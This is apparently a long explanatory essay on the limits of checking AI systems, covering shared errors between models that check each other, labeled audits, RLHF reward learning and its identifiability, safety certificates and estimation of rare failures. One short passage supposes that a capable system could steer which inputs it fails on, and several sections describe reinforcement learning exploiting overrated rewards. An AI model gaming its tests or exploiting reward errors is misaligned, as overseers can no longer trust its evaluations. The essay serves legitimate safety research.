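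In the example with three inputs, suppose the true slope is 10 instead of 2 and the weak labels stay the same. The strong model and the misfit of 0.5 do not change, but the weak model's squared error is now 48.67 and the strong model's is 48.17. The strong model is still better by exactly 0.5, so the theorem holds. Coarse and fine finite element solutions form the same kind of triangle, with the right angle at the fine solution, so the user needs $\beta$ as well as the difference.

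Disagreement also doesn't show which model is better. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that a more accurate model labeled data for a less capable one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy relative to its teacher. Model size doesn't reliably show which is better either. When they reduced the pretraining data, the smaller network learned the more useful features, and the misfit again measured a loss of accuracy.

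### When two models accept the same false claim

Usually the two models judge the same material, and the checking model has not learned from the other's labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies a simple version of this, in which two models independently decide whether to accept each of a fixed list of claims. A false agreement occurs when both accept a false claim, and nobody investigates it because the models agree.

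Suppose the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 0.5 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 2.5 percent. It can reach 5 percent if the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, in which case it catches none of them.

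All the quantities in this formula require labels. Gorbett and colleagues show how to get a lower bound without them by extending the consistency checks for one model to two. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they might pair "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor.

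Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true one. The rate of false agreement is 10 percent and the floor is 6 percent. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which we can't distinguish from agreement on the truth without knowing the answers.

An upper bound on false agreement is also possible, but rarely useful. Suppose the models accept at least one claim in common in 90 of the 100 pairs. They contradict themselves in 6 of these, and in the other 84 they accept exactly one claim in common. If that claim is true every time, false agreement is 6 percent, and if it is false every time, false agreement is 90 percent. The observed answers are the same in both cases. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these bounds are sharp, so no analysis of the unlabeled answers can narrow them without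 an additional assumption.

The study tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of movie reviews. The study compared the models' yes-or-no answers with the results of probes trained on labeled claims to detect truth from the models' activations.

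The models answered yes too often, and pairs of models originally accepted the same false claim 30.2 percent of the time. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The first four rows of the table use the simpler of two kinds of probe. The last two rows cover both kinds and give the range of medians across three datasets, which cover implication, movie reviews and questions about a passage.

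| | Models' answers, adjusted | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Share of jointly accepted claims that are false | 8–37% | 5–22% |
| Share that the floor certifies as false | 2–11% | 0.5–5% |

The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Even so, when the better probe was wrong, a second probe disagreed with it only about 40 percent of the time.

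The floor detected 71 to 98 percent of the false agreements in the models' original answers, but much of this came from their tendency to say yes. After the adjustment, it detected 30 to 78 percent. Probes trained on both claims of each pair rarely gave contradictory answers, and for one kind of probe, the floor detected only 5 percent of the false agreements on questions about a passage. Training models to be consistent could therefore lower the floor even if they share just as many errors.

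The guarantee depends on every pair containing exactly one true claim. Generating complements automatically will sometimes produce a pair with two false claims, and two models that accept both would then count only once towards the floor. If both claims are true, the floor can include a shared error that did not occur. The experiments used existing claims, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, but they did not test this.

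### Do models from different families help?

Many developers choose a checking model from another company, hoping that it will make different mistakes. In these experiments, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 for one kind of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 for the other. But false agreement fell only for the first kind, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent for the second.

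Part of the explanation is that two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without those two models, false agreement fell by about one point for one kind of probe and did not change for the other. The one-point benefit was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has little effect.

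False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs of models and datasets, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families. Adding more models may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine frontier models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

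In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the error rates of several observers from their answers alone. Their estimator assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know the right answer to a question, learning that one observer got it wrong does not change the probability that another did.

A simplified version shows how much this assumption contributes. Suppose three models err equally often on true and false claims, with error rates $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. If models $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of claims, conditional independence implies

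$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j).$$

Three models form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown error rates. If the pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of claims, the error rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent. (Rates of 90, 80 and 70 percent also solve the equations, so the user has to assume that the models do better than guessing.)

Now suppose that on a fifth of the claims, all three models share a misconception and give the same wrong answer. On the rest they err independently, as before. The best model's true error rate rises from 10 to 28 percent. Pairwise agreement also rises, to 79.2, 72.8 and 69.6 percent, but the equations' estimate of the best model's error rate falls to 8.8 percent because the method treats shared mistakes as correct answers.

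This also happened with real models. Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene estimator to calculate a ceiling on false agreement for each pair of models. On movie reviews, the measured rate of false agreement exceeded the supposed ceiling for about two thirds of the pairs.

Adding more models cannot remove the problem. Chang and Zhang (2026, *Multi-Agent Screening*) prove that if models' answers are related to the truth only through a shared representation, the pattern of answers is the same however that representation relates to the truth. If the representation fully determines the group's decision, a consensus that is always right can produce the same data as one that is always wrong. When its assumptions hold, the Dawid–Skene method can recover how often each model departs from a hidden factor that explains their agreement, but it cannot determine from the answers whether that factor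 is the truth.

### What a labeled audit adds

An audit avoids these assumptions by having people find the right answers for a random sample of cases. Suppose two models agree on 10,000 answers and people check a random 300 of them. If 15 are wrong, the estimated error rate for all 10,000 is 5 percent, with a margin of roughly 2.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The calculation is the same whether the models' errors are independent or completely shared. Auditing a million agreed answers with the same precision would take hardly any more labels.

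Chang and Zhang give an example in which three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers and pass 200 to human experts, who accept 120. The experts don't read the other 800, so the reviewers may have found all the acceptable papers or as few as 13 percent of them.

The overlap between reviewers helps estimate how many acceptable papers they missed. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not pass, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If their finds were independent, the number that all three missed would be $30 \times 30 / 6 = 150$. If each of the first two is more likely to find a paper that the other found, all three reviewers missed at least 150 papers and together found at most 44 percent of the acceptable ones. Specialists who cover different subjects could violate this weaker assumption.

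To estimate the number of missed papers without assumptions about the reviewers, the experts have to read some of the 800. A random sample of 192 is enough to estimate this number to within 50 papers with 95 percent confidence. A simpler formula that is valid for any population gives a sample size of 473. The required sample size does not depend on the number of AI reviewers.

To find out only which of two models is more accurate, people can skip the cases where the models agree, because those add equally to both scores. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) show in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* that this shortcut can fail for the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

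In one example, two models disagree on three items out of ten. Labels for those three show that the second model is more accurate, but either model could have the higher F1 score, depending on the labels of the other seven items. The second model's accuracy could also be anything from 20 to 90 percent, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it is good. Across 3,200 pairs of models, each tested on 500 items, choosing a model whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the better one's took an average of 75 labels, including about 55 for items on which the models disagreed.

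The labels need to come from the kind of data people will use the models on. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false agreements from the models' activations. On the dataset it was trained on, the detector ranked a false agreement as more suspicious than a correct one 82 percent of the time. On a new dataset this fell to about 64 percent, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than guessing. A simpler score, based on the probes' confidence, needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes and was right 71 to 77 percent of the time.

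An audit can also measure $\beta$ by comparing the error rates of a weak and a strong model on the same sample. The developer doesn't need $\beta$ for that sample, because the labels already give both error rates. But knowing $\beta$ could save work on later batches, where the developer would need only the disagreement rate, provided the questions remain similar. If the auditors have the same misconceptions as the models, they will mark the shared errors as correct.

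## Learning what people want from their judgments

An audit's quality depends on the people who carry it out, and reward learning relies on people even more, because their judgments define the target as well as check it. The equations, proofs and consistency checks in earlier sections all started from a written condition. Nobody can write a rule that separates good advice from bad in every conversation, so developers collect people's judgments, train a model to predict them, and then train the AI system to score well on that model.

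### From comparisons to a reward

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the predominant way of aligning language models with what people want. People see a prompt and two responses, $a$ and $b$, and choose the better one. Developers usually assume that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that

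$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, people choose at random between responses with equal rewards. They pick the better response 73 percent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95 percent of the time if it is higher by 3. A network called a reward model learns the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher learned rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, training maximizes the learned reward alone, and responses get worse.

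A developer can test the reward model on choices it has not seen, but this measures only how well it predicts the people who made the choices. Let $\hat R$ be the learned reward, $H$ the reward that unlimited labels would imply, and $R^*$ the reward that matches the intention. For any norm,

$$\|\hat R - R^*\| \;\le\; \|\hat R - H\| + \|H - R^*\|.$$

The first term on the right is the error relative to the labels, and more labels can reduce it. The second is the error in the labels themselves, which plays the same role as the gap between a proof's specification and what people intended it to specify.

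The labels alone cannot determine the second term or give a finite upper bound on it. Suppose 73 percent of labelers prefer a long medical answer to a short one, so $H$ puts the long answer ahead by 1. If the long answer really is better by 1, the labels' gap is exactly right. But if the long answer contains a mistake that most labelers missed, the people responsible for the system might put the short one ahead by 2, and the labels' gap would be wrong by 3. Any formula that uses only the labels returns the same number in both cases, so that number must be at least 3 to be a valid upper bound in both. Since the mistake could be arbitrarily serious, no finite number is a valid upper bound in every case.

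Agreement among labelers doesn't show that their labels match the intention, because labelers can share mistakes, as the annotators of the blog posts did. A developer can pay experts to review a sample more carefully, which measures the distance from the ordinary labels to the experts' judgments. But the second term then becomes the distance from the experts' judgments to the intention, which is still unmeasured.

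### Certificates that rely on a learned judge

Chittepu and colleagues add a statistical safety test to RLHF. Their method trains a candidate model on one set of prompts and tests it on another. A cost model, trained on people's judgments of which of two responses is more harmful, scores the candidate's responses to the test prompts. The method then computes an upper bound on the average cost at a chosen confidence level. If the bound is zero or less, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

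Suppose the candidate's responses to 1,000 test prompts have an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is

$$-0.10 + 1.646 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx -0.022,$$

so the candidate passes. Now suppose 2 percent of the responses contain a kind of harm that labelers rarely notice, and the cost model scores each of them 10 too low. The true average cost is 0.10, which is unsafe, but the calculation doesn't change. The method limits the probability of returning an unsafe model, where "unsafe" means that the cost model's average score is too high.

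Comparisons do not determine the cost model's zero point. Adding 1 to every score leaves the gap between any two responses unchanged, so the scores fit the labels just as well, but the candidate now fails with a bound of 0.978. Subtracting 1 would let many worse candidates pass. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, so something else has to set the zero point. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, sets the zero point using extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones.

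*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, presented at ICLR in 2026, points out that certificates of this kind can fail when they rely on proxy data, such as inferred feedback or a learned evaluator's scores. Proxy data can introduce dependencies that violate the certificate's statistical assumptions, so a system can appear certified while breaking its safety constraint.

The example with 1,000 prompts shows how much a dependency can matter. If each score had its own independent error of about 0.5, most of the errors would cancel, and the average would be off by about 0.016. If one evaluator produced all the scores and had learned values 0.5 too low, the average would be off by 0.5. The computed margin would be 0.078 either way. The ICLR paper derives sufficient conditions for a valid certificate. Independence alone would correct the margin but not a bias that all the labelers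 share.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

The undetermined zero point is an example of partial identifiability, where several reward functions fit the data equally well, even if the data is unlimited. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show that this ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. Adding a constant to all the costs doesn't change which response is least harmful, but it can change whether the average cost is below zero.

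Potential shaping is an ambiguity of the harmless kind, at least in the environment where the learning took place. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Skalse and colleagues credit the idea to Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that this change never affects which policies are optimal.

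Suppose a robot can either pick up a package and deliver it on the next step, or sweep the yard and stop. The intended reward is 10 for delivery and 6 for sweeping. Let the potential be 10 while the robot holds the package and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped reward for picking up the package is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, and for delivering it $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$.

| | Intended reward | Shaped reward |
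|---|---|---|
| Picking up the package | 0 | 9 |
| Delivering it | 10 | 0 |
| Sweeping the yard | 6 | 6 |
| Total for the package, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 9 | 9 |
| Total for the package, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 5 | 9 |

The two rewards seem to express different wishes, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the package is worth 9 and sweeping is worth 6 under both. The robot can't profit by picking up the package again and again, because the shaped reward charges 10 for dropping it, which discounting reduces to 9. In general, the added terms cancel along any path:

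$$\left(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right) + \gamma\left(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right) + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every path from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of the paths doesn't change. Someone who watched a perfectly rational robot forever could not tell which of the two rewards it was pursuing, but they could use either one to train a second robot for the same yard.

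### Using the reward in another environment

Now suppose the second robot uses a discount factor of 0.5. Under the intended reward, the package is worth 5, so the robot should instead sweep the yard, which is worth 6. Under the shaped reward, the package is still worth 9, so the robot picks it up. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that after any change in the discount factor, however small, two rewards that fit the original behavior can be as far apart as a reward and its opposite. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

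A slight change in the environment can do the same. Suppose an action takes the robot to the front door or the back door with equal probability, and the intended reward is 10 for the front and 0 for the back. The robot's choices depend only on the average, which is 5. A reward of −995 for the front and 1,005 for the back has the same average, so it fits the robot's behavior just as well. If the probability of reaching the front door rises to 51 percent, the intended average becomes 5.1 and the other becomes −15. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever an action's outcome probabilities change, its average learned reward can take any value. They note that this result relies on letting the reward depend on the state that follows the action, as it does here.

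Better data can remove some of these ambiguities. If people compare single steps, they will say they prefer the front door. If people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons between pieces of behavior of any length determine every reward except those for steps that were impossible in the original environment.

People's mistakes help show how strongly they prefer one option to another. If they never made any, their choices would show only that they prefer A to B and B to C, which isn't enough to decide between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If they choose A over B 55 percent of the time and B over C 95 percent of the time, the formula also shows that B is much closer in value to A than to C.

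### When the model of people is wrong

Inferring a reward from behavior requires a model of how people's behavior depends on what they want. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 sweeps the yard, which is worth 6, instead of delivering a package, because the delivery's value of 10 is discounted to 5. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that delivery is worth less than $6/0.9 \approx 6.7$. A system that plans with 0.9 and this learned reward will sweep the yard, although the true value of delivery, discounted by 0.9, is 9.

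Most methods assume that people discount exponentially, by a factor of $\gamma^t$. But Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience declines as the delay gets longer, describes people better.

How much error a learner can tolerate in its model of people depends on what it has to recover. Some learners assume that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. Skalse and Abate prove that such a learner will still rank all policies correctly if it is wrong about how error-prone people are, but not if its model is wrong in any other way. It can find just the optimal policies under a weaker condition, that people take every action at least some of the time and take the best ones most often. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a wrong model of people caused large errors in the learned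 reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

Skalse and Abate also prove that behavior very close to what the model predicts can still lead to a completely wrong reward. For example, people choose a response 50.025 percent of the time if its reward is 0.001 higher than the alternative's, and 49.975 percent of the time if it is 0.001 lower. The preference has reversed, but it would take about 16 million comparisons to distinguish either rate from 50 percent at two standard errors. The proof requires people to be almost indifferent to everything, as in this example. Skalse and Abate expect such cases to be unlikely and suggest excluding very small rewards.

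### A tiny average error can still cause a large loss

A small error in the learned reward could lead to very bad behavior even if the labels are perfect, only one reward fits them and the environment never changes. Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

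Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the data, as a fraction of the true reward's range, and let $D$ be the share of the data that comes from each state-action pair. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a condition that guarantees a regret below $L$ for any policy that is optimal under the learned reward:

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R} \cdot \min D \cdot L.$$

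Here $R$ is the true reward for one step, and $J$ is the total discounted reward that a policy collects. The total can't vary by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of $R$, so the factors before $\min D$ multiply to at most $1/\sqrt{2}$. With a million equally sampled pairs, $\min D$ is one in a million. For $L = 0.1$, even the most favorable case requires

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{0.000001 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.00000007,$$

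or about 7 in 100 million. In the terms of the earlier sections, the stability constant is at least 1.4 million.

The requirement is so strict because an average over a million pairs can hide a large error on one of them. For example, a system might choose among a million responses, of which the best is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and another is worth 0.9. If a reward model rates the 0.9 response slightly above 1 and every other response correctly, its average error is just over one in ten million, but the system chooses that response and has a regret of 0.1. If the model's only error is instead to rate the worst response slightly above the best, its average error is still only about one in a million, but the regret is 1.

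The $\varepsilon$ in the condition is also the error relative to the true reward. A developer can measure error only relative to the labels, so even very high test accuracy would not show that the condition holds.

### Gaps in the data, and the penalty that should cover them

Fluri and colleagues also fix the permitted average error in advance and ask which datasets are safe. A dataset is unsafe if some bad policy visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model that overrates those pairs can still meet the error limit if it is right everywhere else.

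Sometimes every possible dataset is unsafe. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a chatbot can give harmful answers in 101 distinct styles, such as different languages or an emoji in place of every space. The shares of the data add up to 100 percent, so at least one style must make up less than 1 percent. Collecting more examples of that style reduces the shares of the others.

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model may not solve this, because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. For a response with probability $p$ under the original model, the penalty is $\beta \log(1/p)$, where $\beta$ sets its weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p$ equal to one in a billion, the penalty is about 2.1, so a reward model that overrates the response by much more than that can make it the preferred answer. If the response were a billion times rarer, the penalty would only double,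 but the response's weight in the training data would fall by a factor of a billion. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF can therefore fail even with the penalty if every prompt has some bad response that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

For training without a penalty, they also derive an exact test of whether a dataset is safe. The test is a list of linear inequalities, but computing their coefficients requires the true reward.

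### How much a worst case shows

One reply is that these results assume the worst possible reward model. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one reward model that meets the error limit leads to bad behavior, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri acknowledges this in a summary, notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and leaves open how many of RLHF's observed failures come from such reward models.

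Suppose the reward model's errors on the million responses are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the reward's range. Even the largest overestimate will probably be below 0.055, so the regret has about a 98 percent chance of staying below 0.1. Yet the average error is 0.008, more than 100,000 times the limit that the theorem requires.

However, real errors are unlikely to be independent. A reward model that has never seen answers in a certain style may overrate all of them for the same reason. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it tends to find these overrated groups. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found failures when they reused learned reward models to train new policies from scratch. A reward model can work well for the policy it was trained alongside because that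 policy never reaches the regions where the model's scores are wrong. The worst-case theorems don't predict how often such failures will happen, but they show that a low average error can't rule them out.

### The objection that there is no target

All these results assume that a true reward exists. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, raised a more basic objection in the paper's first version, which describes developers' repeated refinement of proxy objectives as "a rational response to the absence of a formal target". If there is no target, the error is undefined, and no residual or constant can bound it. (Agarwal then grants a target for the sake of argument and proves impossibility theorems that do not depend on this objection.)

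The best reply comes from numerical analysis. The bound on the error in the string's approximate shape used only two conditions on the true shape, that it balances the load and is fixed at both ends. A bound on alignment error would likewise need conditions on the intended behavior, not a full description of it.

Conditions can be useful even when vague. Suppose people can't agree on exact scores for three responses to a dangerous request, but they agree on a range for each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal with an explanation gets 0.6 to 0.8, general safety information gets 0.5 to 0.9, and working instructions get 0 to 0.1. Whatever the exact scores are, refusing with an explanation scores at most $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ below the best response, while giving the instructions scores at least $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ below it.

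The objection is therefore wrong in its general form. The conditions define a set of possible targets, and the error is at most the distance from the system's behavior to the farthest target in the set. For the string, the conditions leave only one target. The practical question is how small a set people can define for intended behavior.

People can state some conditions with confidence. They can prohibit particular actions, such as revealing a user's password. They can also require that a factual answer not depend on the user's politics, or that a dangerous request get the same treatment in every language. Any violation proves an error, but a system that refuses every request would meet all these conditions, so meeting them proves little. To rule out such a system, people must also state what helpful answers contain, which is much harder for requests nobody has seen.

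For neural networks that solve equations, a limit on how fast the residual could change extended the guarantee from the sampled points to the points between them. There is no known equivalent for intended behavior. "Can I mix bleach with water?" and "Can I mix bleach with ammonia?" differ by one word, but the second mixture gives off toxic gas. Extending a guarantee from tested requests to similar ones would require a measure of distance under which nearby requests always should get similar answers, and defining that measure would require much of the missing knowledge about which answers people want.

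People may also state conditions that conflict, as the scientists advising a student might, and someone then has to decide whose conditions count.

### Treating intention as a population of requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops the reply into a statistical method. It represents an intention by a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. Doing better on the first can't make up for failing the second, whereas it could if the two losses were averaged together.

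The developer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on others drawn at random from the same population. For each requirement, the score is zero if the average loss is within the threshold, and otherwise the square of the excess. The misalignment gap is the average score over the whole population minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate it to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

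$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\log(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

new requirements, and to test $\lceil 1/\varepsilon \rceil$ examples for each of them and for each of $N$ random draws from the training requirements. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95 percent confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples.

This is less precise than it sounds, because the scores are squares. If the loss on every requirement exceeded its threshold by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score would be only 0.09. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. With a more efficient estimator, the number of examples grows with the square of $1/\varepsilon$ instead of the cube.

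The guarantee holds for any system, however it was trained, as long as the developer fixes the system before drawing the test requirements. A small gap together with a low score on the training requirements bounds the average violation over the population, and nobody has to know the ideal behavior. A small gap alone isn't enough, because a system can fail the training and test requirements equally badly.

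The population of requirements takes the place of the missing target, and its quality depends on the people who define it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that accurately capture an intention is still an open problem. Random sampling also assumes a population to draw from, but a developer usually has a list that a few people wrote. If none of them thought of flooded roads, no requirement about flooded roads will appear in training or in the test, however many requirements the developer draws.

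## Rare failures and systems that respond to the test

Even with a complete list of requirements, tests on random samples bound only the average failure rate. A system with a low average failure rate can still fail disastrously on a few inputs, and a capable system might influence which inputs those are.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests, sampled at random from the situations it will face, without a failure. If its failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.001. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1 percent, a rate that would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

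The calculation also assumes that use resembles testing. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in testing and $Q(x)$ its probability in deployment. If deployment makes no input more than 50 times as likely as testing did, then

$$\sum_{x \text{ fails}} Q(x) \;\le\; 50 \sum_{x \text{ fails}} P(x) \;\le\; 50 \times 0.1\% = 5\%.$$

The real failure rate reaches 5 percent only if every failure falls on inputs that are 50 times as likely in deployment as in testing, but the test results don't rule that out. The factor of 50 acts like a stability constant, and the tester has to get it from knowledge of deployment.

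If deployment contains inputs that testing could never produce, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. For example, tests in English don't bound the failure rate in Welsh. If we knew that 2 percent of uses would be in Welsh, we could cover the worst case by adding 2 percentage points to the bound, but nobody knows what share of a general-purpose assistant's future inputs will be of a kind missing from the tests. Users who search for failures can also make a rare input far more than 50 times as likely.

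### Estimating failures too rare to sample

One response is to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting to see one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the inputs come from a formally specified distribution.

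They tested it on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight input distributions, such as random English words, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and recorded how often each token (a word or word fragment) was the top prediction. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with computation equivalent to only 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would almost always miss the chosen token.

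Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when an input contains two particular words, each of which independently appears in one input in 10,000, so the failure rate is one in 100 million. If the tester instead draws inputs in which each word independently appears half the time, a quarter of the inputs fail. Each failing input is now $(0.5/0.0001)^2 = 25$ million times as likely as before, so the tester counts it as one 25-millionth of a failure. The average is $0.25/25{,}000{,}000$, or one in 100 million, and 1,000 draws estimate it with a relative standard error of about 5.5 percent.

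This works only if the tester can find the two words. Wu and Hilton's methods look for them using gradients, which indicate how much changing a token would raise the target output's score. One method adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Activation extrapolation works without a failing input. The better of the two versions tested splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated in the sample. It combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It then counts how many of the synthetic activations would produce the target token.

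Both importance sampling methods beat this approach, which beat a method that fits a bell curve to the scores. The bell curve method did barely better than the best constant guess. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that adjusts positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

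Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that these scores relied on the ground truth. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unavailable in real use. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous mistake for a safety estimate. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

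Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be the last of nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. At each step the method discards the activations that fall short, then copies and varies the rest. Its estimates were less biased than those of activation extrapolation, but activation extrapolation did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily, because it usually overestimated. Neither method guarantees an upper bound, since activation extrapolation did not always overestimate and the new method sometimes fell far below the true probability, most visibly on random hexadecimal strings.

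These experiments concern single tokens, but the failures people worry about involve long outputs and actions. Newer methods estimate the probability of whole outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts computation toward partly written responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks, including with large modern models.

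The ideal guide for such a search would be the probability, given each partial response, that the event will eventually occur. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that this probability, before the model has written anything, is the number we want to estimate. The test functions for the stretched string had the same difficulty, since the best one was the unknown error.

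### Arguments that fall short of proof

Sometimes finding a failing input is infeasible but estimating the probability of failure is easy. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is computationally infeasible, but a random input has about a one in $2^{256}$ chance of producing it.

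*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to extend this kind of reasoning to neural networks. ARC studies heuristic estimators, which would take a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on them. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts only steps that are certain, a heuristic estimator could assume that two things are independent until an argument shows a connection.

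One of ARC's examples has five true-or-false variables and three conditions, each of which fails for one in eight random settings of the variables. If we presume the conditions are independent, we estimate the probability that all three hold as $(7/8)^3 \approx 0.670$. But the first two can never fail together, because the first fails only when a certain variable is true and the second only when it is false. Both then hold with probability $6/8$, and the estimate becomes $6/8 \times 7/8 \approx 0.656$. In fact no two of the three can fail together, so the true probability is $1 - 3/8 = 0.625$. Both estimates are reasonable given the arguments considered at the time, but neither comes with a bound on its error.

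Presuming independence can greatly underestimate the probability of a rare failure. ARC imagines a catastrophe that requires 20 features of a network to be active at once, each active on one input in 100. Presuming independence gives a probability of $10^{-40}$. If the features were always active on the same inputs, the true probability would be 1 percent.

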